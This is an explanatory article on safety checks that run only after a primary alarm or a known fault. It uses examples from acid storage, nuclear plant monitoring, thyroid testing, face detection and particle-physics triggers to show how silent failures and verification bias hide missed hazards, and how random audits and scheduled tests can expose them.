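# Safety checks that run only after another alarm: how conditional monitoring hides failures

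## What a conditional check is and where it leaves a gap

Many safety systems monitor for danger in two steps. One instrument runs all the time. A second check, usually slower or more expensive, runs only after an alarm from the first instrument, a report that the first instrument has broken, or a signal that switches the second check on. Factories, hospitals and aircraft all use such systems, and developers of AI models stage some of their safety tests in a similar way. This saves a lot of work, but if the first instrument breaks and nobody notices, nothing triggers the second check and the danger goes unmonitored.

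In an invented example, a chemical works stores concentrated sulphuric acid in a steel tank and warms it in winter with a hot-water coil. If the coil leaks, the water heats and dilutes the acid, and diluted acid corrodes steel much faster than concentrated acid does. A float gauge measures the liquid level continuously and sounds an alarm if it rises when nobody is filling the tank. A technician then puts on protective clothing, draws a sample and measures the acid's strength. Nobody samples the tank unless the alarm sounds.

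Now suppose the float sticks. The coil starts to leak and the level rises, but the reading doesn't change. No alarm sounds, so the technician has no reason to go out, and nobody runs the laboratory test that would have found the water within the hour.

The *hazard* is the dangerous condition that the monitoring exists to catch, in this case water in the acid. The float gauge is the *primary check*, which runs all the time, or should. The laboratory test is a *conditional check*, because it waits for a *trigger*, and here the trigger is the alarm. ("Condition monitoring", which sounds almost the same, is the engineers' name for tracking wear in machines.)

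How the gauge fails matters a great deal. If its display goes blank, an operator notices and calls for a repair. A failure that someone can see and act on is called a *revealed failure*. A false alarm is also a revealed failure. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives the example of a closed relay that opens and shuts down a plant when nothing is wrong. The standards call this a "safe failure", a term many people dislike because a needless shutdown is not safe.

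The stuck float is an *unrevealed failure*, one that stays hidden until a test or a real emergency exposes it. Engineers also call such failures latent, or dangerous undetected. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) defines an unrevealed dangerous failure more narrowly, as one that the equipment's self-test diagnostics do not detect. Green's remedy is the *proof test*, a regular test designed to expose these failures in every component of a safety function.

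Safety devices are prone to unrevealed failure because they mostly sit idle. A pump that runs all day shows its faults within the day, but an alarm switch that hasn't been needed for months may have been broken all that time. *Safety Instrumented Systems* advises worrying less about how a safety system operates than about how it fails, and gives this as the underlying reason dormant safety systems differ from active control systems. However, *Unrevealed Failures of Safeguards Used in Process Hazard Analysis* includes basic process control systems, which run all day, among the safeguards that may have unrevealed failures, along with alarm switches and check valves (which let fluid through in only one direction).

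People can also miss the hazard when every instrument works. Suppose the acid tank has a valve that releases liquid whenever the level starts to rise. If the coil leaks water into the tank, the valve releases an equal volume and the level holds steady. The gauge and valve both work as designed, and together they hide the leak. This is an example of *masking*, in which the working of one component or the state of one signal keeps people from noticing a hazard or another component's failure.

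### Three kinds of trigger

At a stadium gate, visitors walk through a metal-detecting arch, and a guard passes a hand-held wand over anyone who sets it off. The guard uses the wand to confirm the alarm and find out whether the metal is a belt buckle or a knife. The wand may well be the better detector, but the guard doesn't use it on a visitor whose knife the arch misses.

When a declared fault triggers the second check, that check replaces a broken instrument. Nuclear power stations are a well-documented example. They discharge slightly radioactive water and gas within set limits, and monitors on the discharge lines measure the radioactivity. *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual Guidance* (Meinke and Essig, 1991) gives voluntary guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on what a station should do when too few of these monitors are working. Discharges from the service water line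 may continue if staff take a grab sample (a single water sample) at least every 12 hours and analyse it with a method that can detect a ten-millionth of a microcurie per millilitre. The same 12-hour rule applies to several of the gas vents, where staff have 24 hours to analyse each sample.

This is about as good as a fault trigger gets. The rule is clear, the interval is short, and the sample covers the same discharge that the monitor would have covered. But it still relies on someone knowing that the monitor is broken. Meinke and Essig define an instrument as operable when it can perform its function. A monitor that has failed without anyone noticing is therefore inoperable, and the 12-hour sampling is already due, but nobody knows to start it.

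A fault in one machine can also trigger a check on its twin. Nuclear stations keep emergency diesel generators in case they lose outside power. *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements* (Marcus, 1993) includes an NRC staff proposal that when one generator breaks down, operators should test the other within 8 hours unless they can rule out a fault that both might share.

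An enabling signal, by contrast, only permits the second monitor to run and doesn't indicate danger or a fault. In many cars, the passenger's seat-belt reminder works only while a sensor in the seat detects someone's weight, so it doesn't chime when the seat is empty. If that sensor fails, an unbelted passenger hears nothing, and the driver has no reason to find the silence odd. *TS 3 4 3 Instrumentation*, a set of unofficial study notes on reactor instrumentation, describes a more elaborate version. As a reactor starts up, responsibility for emergency shutdown passes between automatic trips that respond to different ranges of neutron flux, and two markers, P-6 and P-10, divide one trip's range from the next. Operators rely on those markers being right when they decide which trip to keep ready.

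### Checks that need no trigger

The alternative is a second check that runs whether or not the primary check raises an alarm, either in parallel with it or on a schedule. Meinke and Essig use both. Where a station discharges liquid continuously, the parallel check is a sampler that draws from the stream the whole time. Staff analyse the collected liquid every week, whatever the monitor's readings.

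The monitors also get scheduled checks, which staff run whether or not anyone suspects a fault. For the service water monitor, staff look at the reading every day and compare it with other instruments where they can. Every month they expose the sensor to a radioactive source to see whether it responds. Every quarter they inject a simulated signal to test the alarm, and every 18 months they calibrate the whole channel. A sensor that fails silently on this line should therefore go undetected for about a month at most, if the source check can catch the fault. Without scheduled tests, the station would have only the grab-sample rule, and the failure could go undetected for years.

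Every three years, inspectors also examine each site's programme for calibrating and testing these monitors, under the NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Onsite Inspection* (2026). In Information Notice 2013-13, the NRC reported a broad range of deficiencies at power stations in design changes, calibration, sampling and maintenance. These impaired the monitors' ability to track discharges adequately.

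### Where the gap falls

In the acid tank example, the works might adopt two rules. If the gauge alarms, the technician takes a sample. If staff know the gauge is broken, the technician takes a sample every shift until someone repairs it. The table shows what happens in each state of the tank and the gauge. A gauge counts as working if it alarms whenever water is getting in. This is generous, because real instruments miss some hazards even in good order.

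| | Gauge working | Gauge broken, staff know | Gauge broken, nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Water in the acid** | The gauge alarms, the technician samples, and the works finds the leak | The technician samples every shift, and the works finds the leak | No alarm and no sample: the leak continues |
| **No water in the acid** | No alarm and no sample, and no need for one | The technician samples every shift and finds nothing | No alarm and no sample: no harm yet, but the gauge stays broken |

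The conditional check is missing when it would matter most, which is when there is water in the acid and the gauge has silently failed. The technician takes a sample only if the gauge alarms or staff know it is broken. In a silent failure, the gauge has not alarmed and staff do not know it is broken, so nobody samples. Even a far more accurate laboratory test would not reveal the leak, because there would be no sample to test. A weekly sample, taken regardless of the gauge, would find the water within seven days.

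An enabling signal that sticks in the "off" position, as with the dead seat sensor, leaves the same gap. If the works had only its alarm rule, the table would have a second gap, because even staff who knew the gauge was broken would have no instruction to sample.

Three of the six states look identical from the control room because the gauge has not raised an alarm and no one is sampling the acid. The acid is fine in two of these states but not in the third.

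### Why engineers make checks wait

Engineers call a check *gated* when they make it wait for a trigger. The acid works could close its gap by sampling on every eight-hour shift, but that would mean 1,095 samples a year. Each sample takes technician and laboratory time and carries some risk of an acid burn. At a nuclear station, the person drawing the sample may instead receive a dose of radiation.

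The NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993), a letter to every holder of a power reactor licence, reported that less testing on running reactors could improve safety, slow the wear on equipment and relieve staff of unnecessary work. The staff papers that Marcus compiled help to explain why. NRC staff looked for tests that could upset a running plant, wore out equipment unnecessarily, exposed workers to more radiation than the result was worth, or were simply an unnecessary burden.

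Conditional checks can also do this kind of harm. Before the change, when one emergency diesel broke down, some stations had to test the other every 8 hours until the first was back in service. Each test added wear to the station's only remaining diesel. The staff recommended a single test instead.

These are arguments for testing less often, which is a milder step than making a test wait for an alarm. The NRC found that only a small fraction of the test intervals should be relaxed. According to the papers from Marcus, most of the changes lengthened an interval, for instance from monthly to quarterly, so the tests still ran on a schedule. The drawbacks of testing that the NRC identified are good reasons to consider gating a check, but the NRC did not endorse gating in its decision.

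The remaining reason is to avoid false alarms, and it can be the strongest. Suppose the laboratory test wrongly reports water in one of every 200 clean samples. If the technician samples on every shift, the works will get five or six false reports a year, and it might empty the tank each time. If the technician samples only when the gauge alarms, and the gauge gives ten false alarms a year, the laboratory will wrongly confirm a false alarm about once in 20 years. Staff are also more likely to believe a true report if they rarely see false ones.

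Gating a check saves resources but leaves a gap. Whether the saving is worth the gap depends on how often the hazard arises, how often the primary check fails silently, how long it stays that way, and how much damage builds up in the meantime. A plant's operator could make rough estimates of most of these, but confirming them is harder, because the operator would learn about silent failures mainly from the checks it has decided not to run. Discovery can take a long time. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study of a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, records that the operator learned of a leak of radioactive liquid at least eight months after it began.

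## How many hazards a gate misses, and why its records do not show it

Even a working gauge misses some leaks. A check's *sensitivity*, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real hazards that it flags. If water leaks into the tank ten times and the gauge alarms for eight of those leaks, its sensitivity is 0.8. The two misses count the same whether the leaks were too slow for the float to register or started while the float was stuck.

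### Two checks in series and in parallel

Suppose the works empties the tank only if the gauge alarms and the laboratory then finds water in the sample. The share of leaks that this pair of checks catches is a product:

(share of leaks that the gauge flags) × (share of those flagged leaks that the laboratory confirms)

The second factor is a share, so it can't be larger than 1, and the product can't be larger than the first factor. A gated pair is therefore never more sensitive than its first check. Even with a perfect laboratory test, the pair would only be as sensitive as the gauge.

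*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) surveys the statistics of medical tests that doctors perform one after another. It calls the gated arrangement conditional or serial testing. In parallel testing, every patient has both tests. One common rule counts the patient as ill if either test is positive, which makes the pair at least as sensitive as the better test.

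Suppose there are 1,000 leaks across many such tanks. The gauges have a sensitivity of 0.8 and the laboratory test 0.9, and for now we assume that the laboratory's misses are independent of the gauges'. In series, the gauges flag 800 leaks and the laboratory confirms 720 of them, so the pair's sensitivity is 0.72. Of the 280 missed leaks, the laboratory test missed 80, and nobody sampled the other 200. In parallel, the laboratory also tests the 200 tanks whose leaks the gauges missed and finds 180 of those leaks. With the 800 that the gauges flagged, the pair detects 980 leaks, a sensitivity of 0.98.

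A gate increases misses but reduces false alarms. If the gauge alarms on 5% of occasions when the acid is fine, and the laboratory wrongly reports water in 2% of clean samples, both are wrong on only 0.1% of those occasions (0.05 × 0.02), while at least one is wrong on 6.9% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). This difference matters a great deal when hazards are rare. The next table applies the same rates to 100,000 inspections, of which 100 involve a real leak.

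| | Series | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaks caught** | 72 | 98 |
| **False alarms** | about 100 | about 6,900 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | 42% | 1.4% |
| **Laboratory tests needed** | 5,075 | 100,000 |

The parallel arrangement catches 26 more leaks, but it needs almost 20 times as many laboratory tests and produces 70 false alarms for every real one. A sensible operator might well choose the gate for a minor hazard, but if a leak could kill someone, catching 26 more may justify the extra tests and false alarms.

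### When both checks miss the same hazards

Two checks often miss the same hazards. For example, a leak too slow to lift the float also puts very little water into the sample. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, calculated among the real hazards only. It is zero when the misses are unrelated and positive when the checks tend to miss the same hazards.

Fanshawe and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sensitivities, the adjustment is

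ρ × √(S₁ × S₂ × (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂))

which comes off the parallel sensitivity. The series sensitivity rises by the same amount. For 0.8 and 0.9 the square root is exactly 0.12. With a correlation of 0.5, the parallel figure falls from 0.98 to 0.92 and the series figure rises from 0.72 to 0.78. The extreme case is one in which every leak that the laboratory would miss is also one that the gauge misses. The correlation is then about 0.67, the parallel figure is 0.90 and the series figure is 0.80.

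Shared misses improve the series figure because the gauge flags the easy leaks, which the laboratory easily confirms. Both checks miss the hard leaks, so removing the gate gains only 10 percentage points instead of 26.

False alarms can be correlated too, and the gate then lets more of them through. If the false alarms in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the series rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, so the works would get about 16 times as many false alarms as it had planned for.

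Fanshawe and colleagues test these ideas on 1,309 patients in Oxford, each of whom had two stool tests for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the second test's misses had been unrelated to the first's, the two together should have found 99% of cancers. They found 90%, because the second test missed the same patient as the first. Ten cancers are far too few to prove much, and the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from about 60% to 98%.

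The patients without cancer provide firmer evidence. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, the second test would have flagged about 13 of those 129, but it flagged 63. A hospital that used the second test to filter out false alarms would keep about five times as many as it would expect from multiplying the two tests' false-alarm rates.

### Chains of many checks

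Losses add up quickly when there are more than two stages. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a well-known example, a program that finds faces in photographs. The program examines each photograph through a very large number of small windows, almost none of which contain a face. A simple classifier checks every window first. The windows it accepts go to a second classifier, the windows the second accepts go to a third, and so on. A window rejected at any stage is not checked again.

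Viola and Jones calculate that ten stages, each keeping 99% of the faces that reach it, together keep about 90% (0.99^10). In exchange, each stage can let through 30% of the non-faces that reach it, because only about six in a million remain after ten stages. Correlation between stages doesn't change these results, since each stage's rate already covers only the windows that reached it.

The final face detector has 32 stages. If each stage passed 99% of the faces that reached it, the detector would keep only 72% of faces. To keep 90%, each stage would have to pass about 99.7%.

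The first stage is therefore deliberately lenient. It uses two simple measurements of light and dark, and Viola and Jones set its threshold low enough to accept nearly every face, along with about 40% of the non-faces. Even so, the average window in a standard set of test photographs needed only eight of a possible 4,297 measurements. Viola and Jones also found that a ten-stage cascade was about as accurate as a single large classifier with the same number of measurements, and nearly ten times faster.

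So a gate can be almost harmless if its first stage accepts many false alarms in order to miss very little. Viola and Jones had photographs in which people had already marked the faces, so they could count how many their detector missed and adjust the thresholds until the losses were acceptable. Most operators, including the acid works, have no comparable record of the hazards their gate should have caught.

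### A gate in the thyroid laboratory

The thyroid gland makes a hormone called thyroxine, or T4. The pituitary gland controls the thyroid by releasing thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). If the thyroid fails, the pituitary releases more TSH, so a high TSH reading is a good indicator of the common form of thyroid failure. In central hypothyroidism, the pituitary fails and can't release the extra TSH, so the patient's T4 falls while the TSH reading may stay normal.

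*Evaluation of Thyroid Hormone Status* (Stedman, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that English laboratories carry out more than 10 million thyroid function tests a year. To save work, the laboratories very often measure TSH first and add T4 only if the TSH is abnormal. This alarm-triggered check, called reflex testing, is most likely to miss a problem when the pituitary has failed, because the pituitary itself produces TSH.

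Several laboratories have measured both TSH and T4 in every patient tested and counted the cases of pituitary failure they found. Wardle, Fraser and Squire (2001), in *Pitfalls in the use of thyrotropin concentration as a first-line thyroid-function test*, analysed 56,000 tests from one year in a population of 471,000 and found 15 patients with pituitary failure that their doctors had not suspected. *Should Free Thyroxine Go Back into the Routine Thyroid Profile?* (2015) reports on 26,106 consecutive tests, which identified 121 patients with normal TSH and low T4. Eight of these patients had undiagnosed pituitary failure, and five of the eight had pituitary tumours. TSH testing alone would have missed all eight, or about one patient for every 3,300 tests.

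A missed case can stay missed for a long time. The Endocrinologist's *Lessons from missed central hypothyroidism* (2018) describes a 57-year-old woman whose doctors had investigated her muscle, joint and heart problems for 20 years. Her TSH was normal, at 2 units. Eventually a clinical biochemist read her history and added the missing thyroid hormone tests.

There is also a good case for the gate. *Initial evaluation of thyroid dysfunction* estimates that testing TSH first could spare as many as 93% of people a T4 test, with a very small risk of missing thyroid disease. In its sample, 169 people had normal TSH but T4 outside the normal range. The paper attributes most of these results to healthy people at the edges of a normal distribution. That is probably right, but one or two pituitary cases could easily go unnoticed in a smooth distribution.

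The strongest recent evidence for the gate comes from Wales. In *Current utility of first-line FT4 and TSH in screening for central hypothyroidism*, Evans, Jacob and colleagues (2024) examined a year of results from each of two health boards, where laboratories measured both hormones in everyone. They found 1,370 patients with low T4 and normal TSH, but only 15 new cases of central hypothyroidism. All 15 patients had other pituitary hormone problems, which doctors found earlier or at about the same time. Evans and colleagues estimated only a 2% to 4% chance that a persistently low T4 meant central hypothyroidism. Most alarms from the extra T4 tests were therefore false, often because of common drugs such as antidepressants.

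After Evans and colleagues excluded patients who were pregnant, had known disease or had results that returned to normal, 634 remained. Doctors fully investigated only 92 of them and found the 15 cases. The 2% to 4% comes from dividing the cases by all 634, which treats the 542 uninvestigated patients as healthy. Among the 92 investigated, 16% had the disease. Doctors presumably chose the more worrying patients to investigate, so the true rate is probably in between. This selection might also explain why every confirmed case had other pituitary problems, since patients with those problems are more likely to get a full investigation.

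National guidance in England and Wales recommends testing TSH first for most adults, and both TSH and thyroid hormone when a doctor suspects pituitary disease. This works only if the doctor has a reason to suspect it. Manchester's hospitals instead offer a TSH-only test for adults who already take thyroid hormone for a known failure of the thyroid itself, according to Hayden (2024), a consultant biochemist there. For new diagnoses, the laboratory still measures both hormones to avoid missing pituitary cases.

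Laboratories in the Netherlands reverse the order. They screen newborns for low T4 first and measure TSH only if the T4 is low. *Neonatal Screening for Congenital Hypothyroidism* reports that this finds central hypothyroidism in about one baby in 20,000. But doctors must recall around 12 babies for each one they diagnose, and the method misses babies whose TSH is rising while their T4 is still normal. In either order, the pair of tests misses patients whose first result looks normal.

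### Why the records look perfect

The Welsh laboratories had a record of the low T4 results that nobody followed up, but a laboratory that tests only TSH would have none. Missing results like these lead to *verification bias*, an error in a check's estimated accuracy when people follow up mainly the cases it flags. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

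Suppose an operator inspects 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a hazard. The first check flags 70% of the hazardous cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so its specificity, the share of safe cases it correctly passes, is 95%. The second check is perfect, but it runs only on cases the first check flagged.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 70 | 495 | 565 |
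| **Not flagged** | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The operator sees only the first row in full. The operator's records contain 70 confirmed hazards, and the first check flagged all of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. It would also be 100% if the check caught only seven hazards in a hundred, because the records would include those seven and omit the other 93. The operator therefore cannot estimate the check's real sensitivity from these records.

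The apparent specificity is just as misleading. The check wrongly flagged all 495 cases that the operator has confirmed as safe, so the specificity calculated from the records would be zero.

This can lead an operator to make the check worse. Staff have to investigate 495 false alarms to find 70 hazards, so someone is likely to suggest a stricter threshold. Suppose the stricter check flags only 1% of safe cases but catches 50 of the 100 hazards. Staff now investigate 149 cases, of which a third are real, compared with one in eight before. The apparent sensitivity is still 100%. The change looks like a success on every measure the operator has, but the number of missed hazards has risen from 30 to 50.

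Researchers make the same mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review, of 112 studies in major medical journals, found the bias in 54%.

In 1983 the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published what is still the standard correction. The idea is to use the unflagged cases that someone did follow up to estimate the hazards among those that nobody did. If 1% of the followed-up, unflagged cases turn out to be hazards, the method assumes that 1% of all the unflagged cases are hazards. The corrected sensitivity is then

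(hazards among flagged cases) ÷ (hazards among flagged cases + estimated hazards among unflagged cases)

The correction requires follow-up of at least some unflagged cases, because otherwise there is no percentage to apply. It also assumes that the followed-up cases are typical of the rest. If doctors biopsy only the low-PSA men who have other symptoms, they will find cancer at a higher rate than in low-PSA men generally, and the corrected sensitivity will be too low.

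Sometimes the full check is too invasive for everyone to have. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the lung arteries that requires an injection of dye. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. That is much better than assuming those patients were healthy, though it could miss a small clot that cleared up by itself.

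### What a random audit can and cannot find

The most reliable way to meet the second assumption is a *random audit*, in which the operator runs the full check on a random sample of the cases that the first check did not flag. A developer of AI models could do the same with the transcripts of test runs that its automated monitors passed as harmless.

Suppose the operator in the example audits 10% of its 9,435 unflagged cases, or 944. The unflagged cases contain 30 hidden hazards, so on average the audit will find three. If it finds three, the operator multiplies by ten and estimates that the gate missed 30. Adding the 70 hazards already known gives a total of 100, so the corrected sensitivity is 70%, which is the true value.

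An audit of this size finds exactly three hazards only about a quarter of the time. It finds six or more about 7% of the time, which would lead the operator to estimate 60 or more missed hazards. It finds none about 4% of the time.

Even with three discoveries, the estimate is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the number of missed hazards could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 88, and the sensitivity could be as high as 92% or as low as 44%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that the corrections work poorly when there are few false negatives, meaning hazards that the test missed. This is because the whole estimate then depends on a handful of cases, and one more or one fewer changes it a lot.

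Unflagged cases may still include hazards even when an audit finds none. Let *p* be the share of unflagged cases that are hazards. The chance that *n* randomly chosen unflagged cases are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if an audit of *n* such cases finds no hazards, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

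For an audit of 944 cases, the limit is 3/944, or about 0.32%, which amounts to 30 hazards across all 9,435 unflagged cases. An audit that finds no hazards is therefore still barely compatible with a first check that misses 30 hazards in every 100.

Stronger assurance requires many more checks. If the unflagged cases contain as few as four hazards, the operator would have to audit about 5,000 of those cases to be 95% sure of finding at least one. Even the 10% audit involves 944 full checks, compared with 565 for all the flagged cases. The operator could instead spread the work over several years. If the 10% audit is repeated every year for ten years and finds 30 hazards in total, the interval narrows to between 20 and 43 missed hazards a year, provided the check and the hazards haven't changed in the meantime.

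### Collisions recorded at random

Particle physicists face this problem at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring-shaped accelerator at CERN near Geneva, where bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Computers can't store all of that data, so a fast system called a trigger selects which crossings to keep. The data it rejects is permanently lost. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* (2016) gives a typical recording rate of 100 to 500 crossings a second for 2010 to 2012, which is at most one crossing in 80,000.

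Physicists can't go back to a rejected collision, so they have to take their random sample as the collisions happen. The ATLAS detector at the LHC has random triggers for this purpose. As *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) explains, they record beam crossings regardless of what is in them, which gives an unbiased sample if the triggers work correctly. Physicists can then apply the ordinary selection rules to that sample and count what the rules would have thrown away.

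Rare events cause the same difficulty here as in the audit. When the beams are weak, fewer than 1% of crossings contain a collision, so a random trigger mostly records empty crossings, as *Minimum Bias and Underlying Event Studies at ATLAS and CMS* (2009) points out. ATLAS has a variation on the random trigger called the zero-bias trigger. When an energetic collision sets off an ordinary trigger, the zero-bias trigger waits for the protons to complete one lap of the ring and then records the next crossing at that point. The first collision does not affect what happens a lap later, but the trigger records more crossings when collisions are more frequent. According to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024), ATLAS kept about ten of these crossings a second in 2022. It uses them to study the detector and to add realistic background to simulated collisions.

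ATLAS physicists have also measured how much one trigger misses by comparing it with another. In *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011), they took the collisions that a separate control trigger had recorded and calculated what share of them the tested trigger had also accepted. They counted any correlation between the two triggers as a source of error. If both triggers tend to miss the same faint collisions, those collisions are left out of the comparison and the tested trigger looks better than it is.

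*A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* proposes a way to get a random sample from data the detector already records. Each crossing usually produces several collisions. When one of them sets off the trigger, the detector records the others too, although they did not cause the recording. These other collisions, which physicists call pileup, are close to a random sample of all the collisions in the machine. It is as if the technician at the acid works, sent out to sample a tank whose alarm had sounded, also sampled the neighbouring tanks whose alarms had not.

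## Fault-triggered checks: when the first instrument fails without showing it

A substitute check, such as the grab samples that nuclear stations take in place of a failed discharge monitor, runs only while staff know about the fault. Its value therefore depends on how much of the instrument's downtime staff know about. Reliability engineers have a standard way to calculate this share, and it is usually tiny for an instrument that gets a full test once a year.

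### Known and hidden downtime

The calculation starts with the rate of dangerous failures, which leave an instrument unable to detect the hazard. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies these failures by whether the instrument's self-test diagnostics detect them. The diagnostics detect some almost at once, for example when a broken wire sends the signal off the scale. The failures they miss are called dangerous undetected, or unrevealed, failures. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect.

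Suppose the acid works replaces its float with an electronic gauge that has ten dangerous failures per million hours, or roughly one every 11 years. The gauge's diagnostics detect 60% of these failures, and a technician repairs them within 24 hours. The other 40% go undetected until the yearly proof test, which takes place every 8,760 hours.

A hidden failure that happens the day after a proof test lasts almost a year, while one that happens the day before the next test lasts a day. On average, a hidden failure lasts half the interval between tests. If T is that interval, the share of time for which the gauge is dead and nobody knows it is about

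(rate of undetected dangerous failures × T) ÷ 2

Engineers call this share the average unavailability. The undetected rate here is four failures per million hours, so the hidden downtime is about 1.75%, or 153 hours a year. For failures the diagnostics detect, the downtime is the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. At six failures per million hours and 24 hours per repair, that is about 0.014%, or 1.25 hours a year.

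If the technician samples the acid by hand only after the diagnostics report a fault, the samples cover about 0.8% of the time the gauge is dead. Staff also know about the fault while they repair a gauge that has just failed its proof test. Counting those hours raises the share to about 1.4%.

These figures are averages over many gauges. In one year, about 96.5% of the gauges have no hidden failure, and the other 3.5% are dead for an average of about six months each.

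The share that the substitute covers is

(coverage × repair time) ÷ (coverage × repair time + (1 − coverage) × T ÷ 2)

The failure rate cancels out of the share of dead hours that the hand samples cover. A gauge that breaks half as often has half as many dead hours, but the samples still cover only 0.8% of them. To raise the share, the works needs better diagnostics or more frequent tests, as the next table shows.

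| Diagnostic coverage | Share of dead time covered, yearly proof test | Share of dead time covered, monthly proof test |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 0.8% | 9% |
| **90%** | 5% | 37% |
| **99%** | 35% | 87% |

With a yearly test, the diagnostics would have to detect about 99.5% of dangerous failures for the substitute to cover half of the dead time. Monthly testing also has a larger direct benefit. At 60% coverage, it cuts hidden downtime from 153 hours a year to about 13.

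The formula is an approximation that works when failures are rare compared with tests. An exact calculation for this gauge gives 1.73% instead of 1.75%. The formula also assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, that the proof test finds every hidden fault, and that the gauge is as good as new afterwards. At US nuclear stations, some of the most important failures didn't fit these assumptions.

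### The rules for coolant leaks

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push hot water containing boric acid through the core at high pressure. Some of this coolant always escapes through pump and valve seals (Chokshi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2005, *Review of Nuclear Power Reactor Coolant System Leakage Events and Leak Detection*). Leakage from an unidentified source is more worrying because it may mean that a pipe or the reactor vessel has cracked. The typical limit on such leakage is one US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute.

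Under NRC guidance from 1973, stations should have at least three separate ways of detecting leaks, each able to pick up a one-gallon-a-minute leak within an hour. One monitor measures the water that collects in a sump in the containment building, which encloses the reactor. Others measure radioactive particles or gas in the building's air. Some stations also measure the water that condenses on the building's air coolers.

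The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse reactors are a template for the operating rules in each station's licence. The section on leak monitors, *RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation* (RCS means reactor coolant system), includes rules for when monitors are inoperable and a schedule of tests for when they seem to be working. The table lists the main rules and tests, along with a water balance from another section.

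| State of the monitors | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| **Only the gas monitor works** | Analyse air samples every 12 hours and restore another monitor within 7 days |
| **Only the sump monitor works** | Restore another monitor within 30 days |
| **No required monitor works** | Start the shutdown procedure immediately |
| **Any state** | Calculate a water balance every 72 hours |
| **Monitors in service** | Check the air radioactivity monitor's reading every 12 hours, test its channel every 92 days, and calibrate the monitors every 18 months |

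A station can set different test intervals under a formal programme. The 12-hour air samples are fault-triggered, but staff run the water balance whether or not the monitors are working. They account for the water entering and leaving the coolant system, subtract the known leaks, and treat whatever is still missing as unidentified leakage. According to the NRC's *Notice of Opportunity for Public Comment on the Proposed Model Safety Evaluation* (2009), the balance is valuable partly because it relies on different instruments from the leak monitors.

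The balance takes about six hours to detect a one-gallon-a-minute leak, compared with less than ten minutes for a typical sump monitor, according to *Materials Reliability Program* (2005), a survey by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. But even if every leak monitor failed without anyone noticing, the next balance should still reveal a leak of that size, roughly three days later at worst.

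That assumes the water balance is accurate. During a leak in March 1990, operators' first estimate from the water balance was 0.5 gallons a minute, according to the NRC. Radioactivity measurements later put the leak at 1.1 to 1.8 gallons a minute, which was over the station's limit. Those measurements take about three hours, so the operators didn't have them when they needed to decide whether to shut down the reactor. They started the shutdown anyway, 12 minutes after the estimate.

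The 2009 notice also proposed relaxing the rule for a plant with no working monitors. Plant staff would have had 72 hours to restore one if they took air samples and calculated a water balance every six hours. The NRC staff argued that these checks would find any significant leak in time, and that an immediate shutdown would put the plant through a large temperature change with no leak monitoring. This argument is reasonable when everyone knows about the fault. The 2021 template nevertheless requires the immediate shutdown.

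### Cleaner coolant and weaker monitors

An air radioactivity monitor detects the radioactive material that escaping coolant carries into the air, not the water itself. Much of that material comes from fuel rods with small defects. If a station uses fuel with fewer defects, its coolant carries less of this material, and the same leak produces a smaller reading.

Chokshi and colleagues report that the 1973 guidance estimated a gas monitor would detect a one-gallon-a-minute leak in about two minutes if 1% of the fuel had failed, and in about 100 minutes if none had. So even by the original estimate, the monitor would have missed the one-hour target when no fuel had failed. Chokshi and colleagues add that both estimates assumed levels of coolant radioactivity that are very high by current standards, so real monitors are slower.

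Indian Point 3, a nuclear station in New York State, reported in a licensing letter that it had based the sensitivity of its monitors on an assumed 1% failed fuel and 0.4 microcuries of radioactive corrosion products per cubic centimetre of coolant. Its actual failed fuel was typically about 0.0001%, and its coolant measured 0.01 to 0.02 microcuries per cubic centimetre, 20 to 40 times less than assumed.

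The NRC warned the industry on 3 August 2005 in Information Notice 2005-24, *Nonconservatism in leakage detection sensitivity*. According to the NRC's 2009 summary, the assumptions about coolant radioactivity might be too generous, so gas monitors might fail to detect a one-gallon-a-minute leak within an hour under some likely operating conditions. Lochbaum (2013), in *Fission Stories #145*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the warning to a report that the owner of the McGuire station sent the NRC in May 2005. Staff there had learned that other stations had the problem and then found it at their own.

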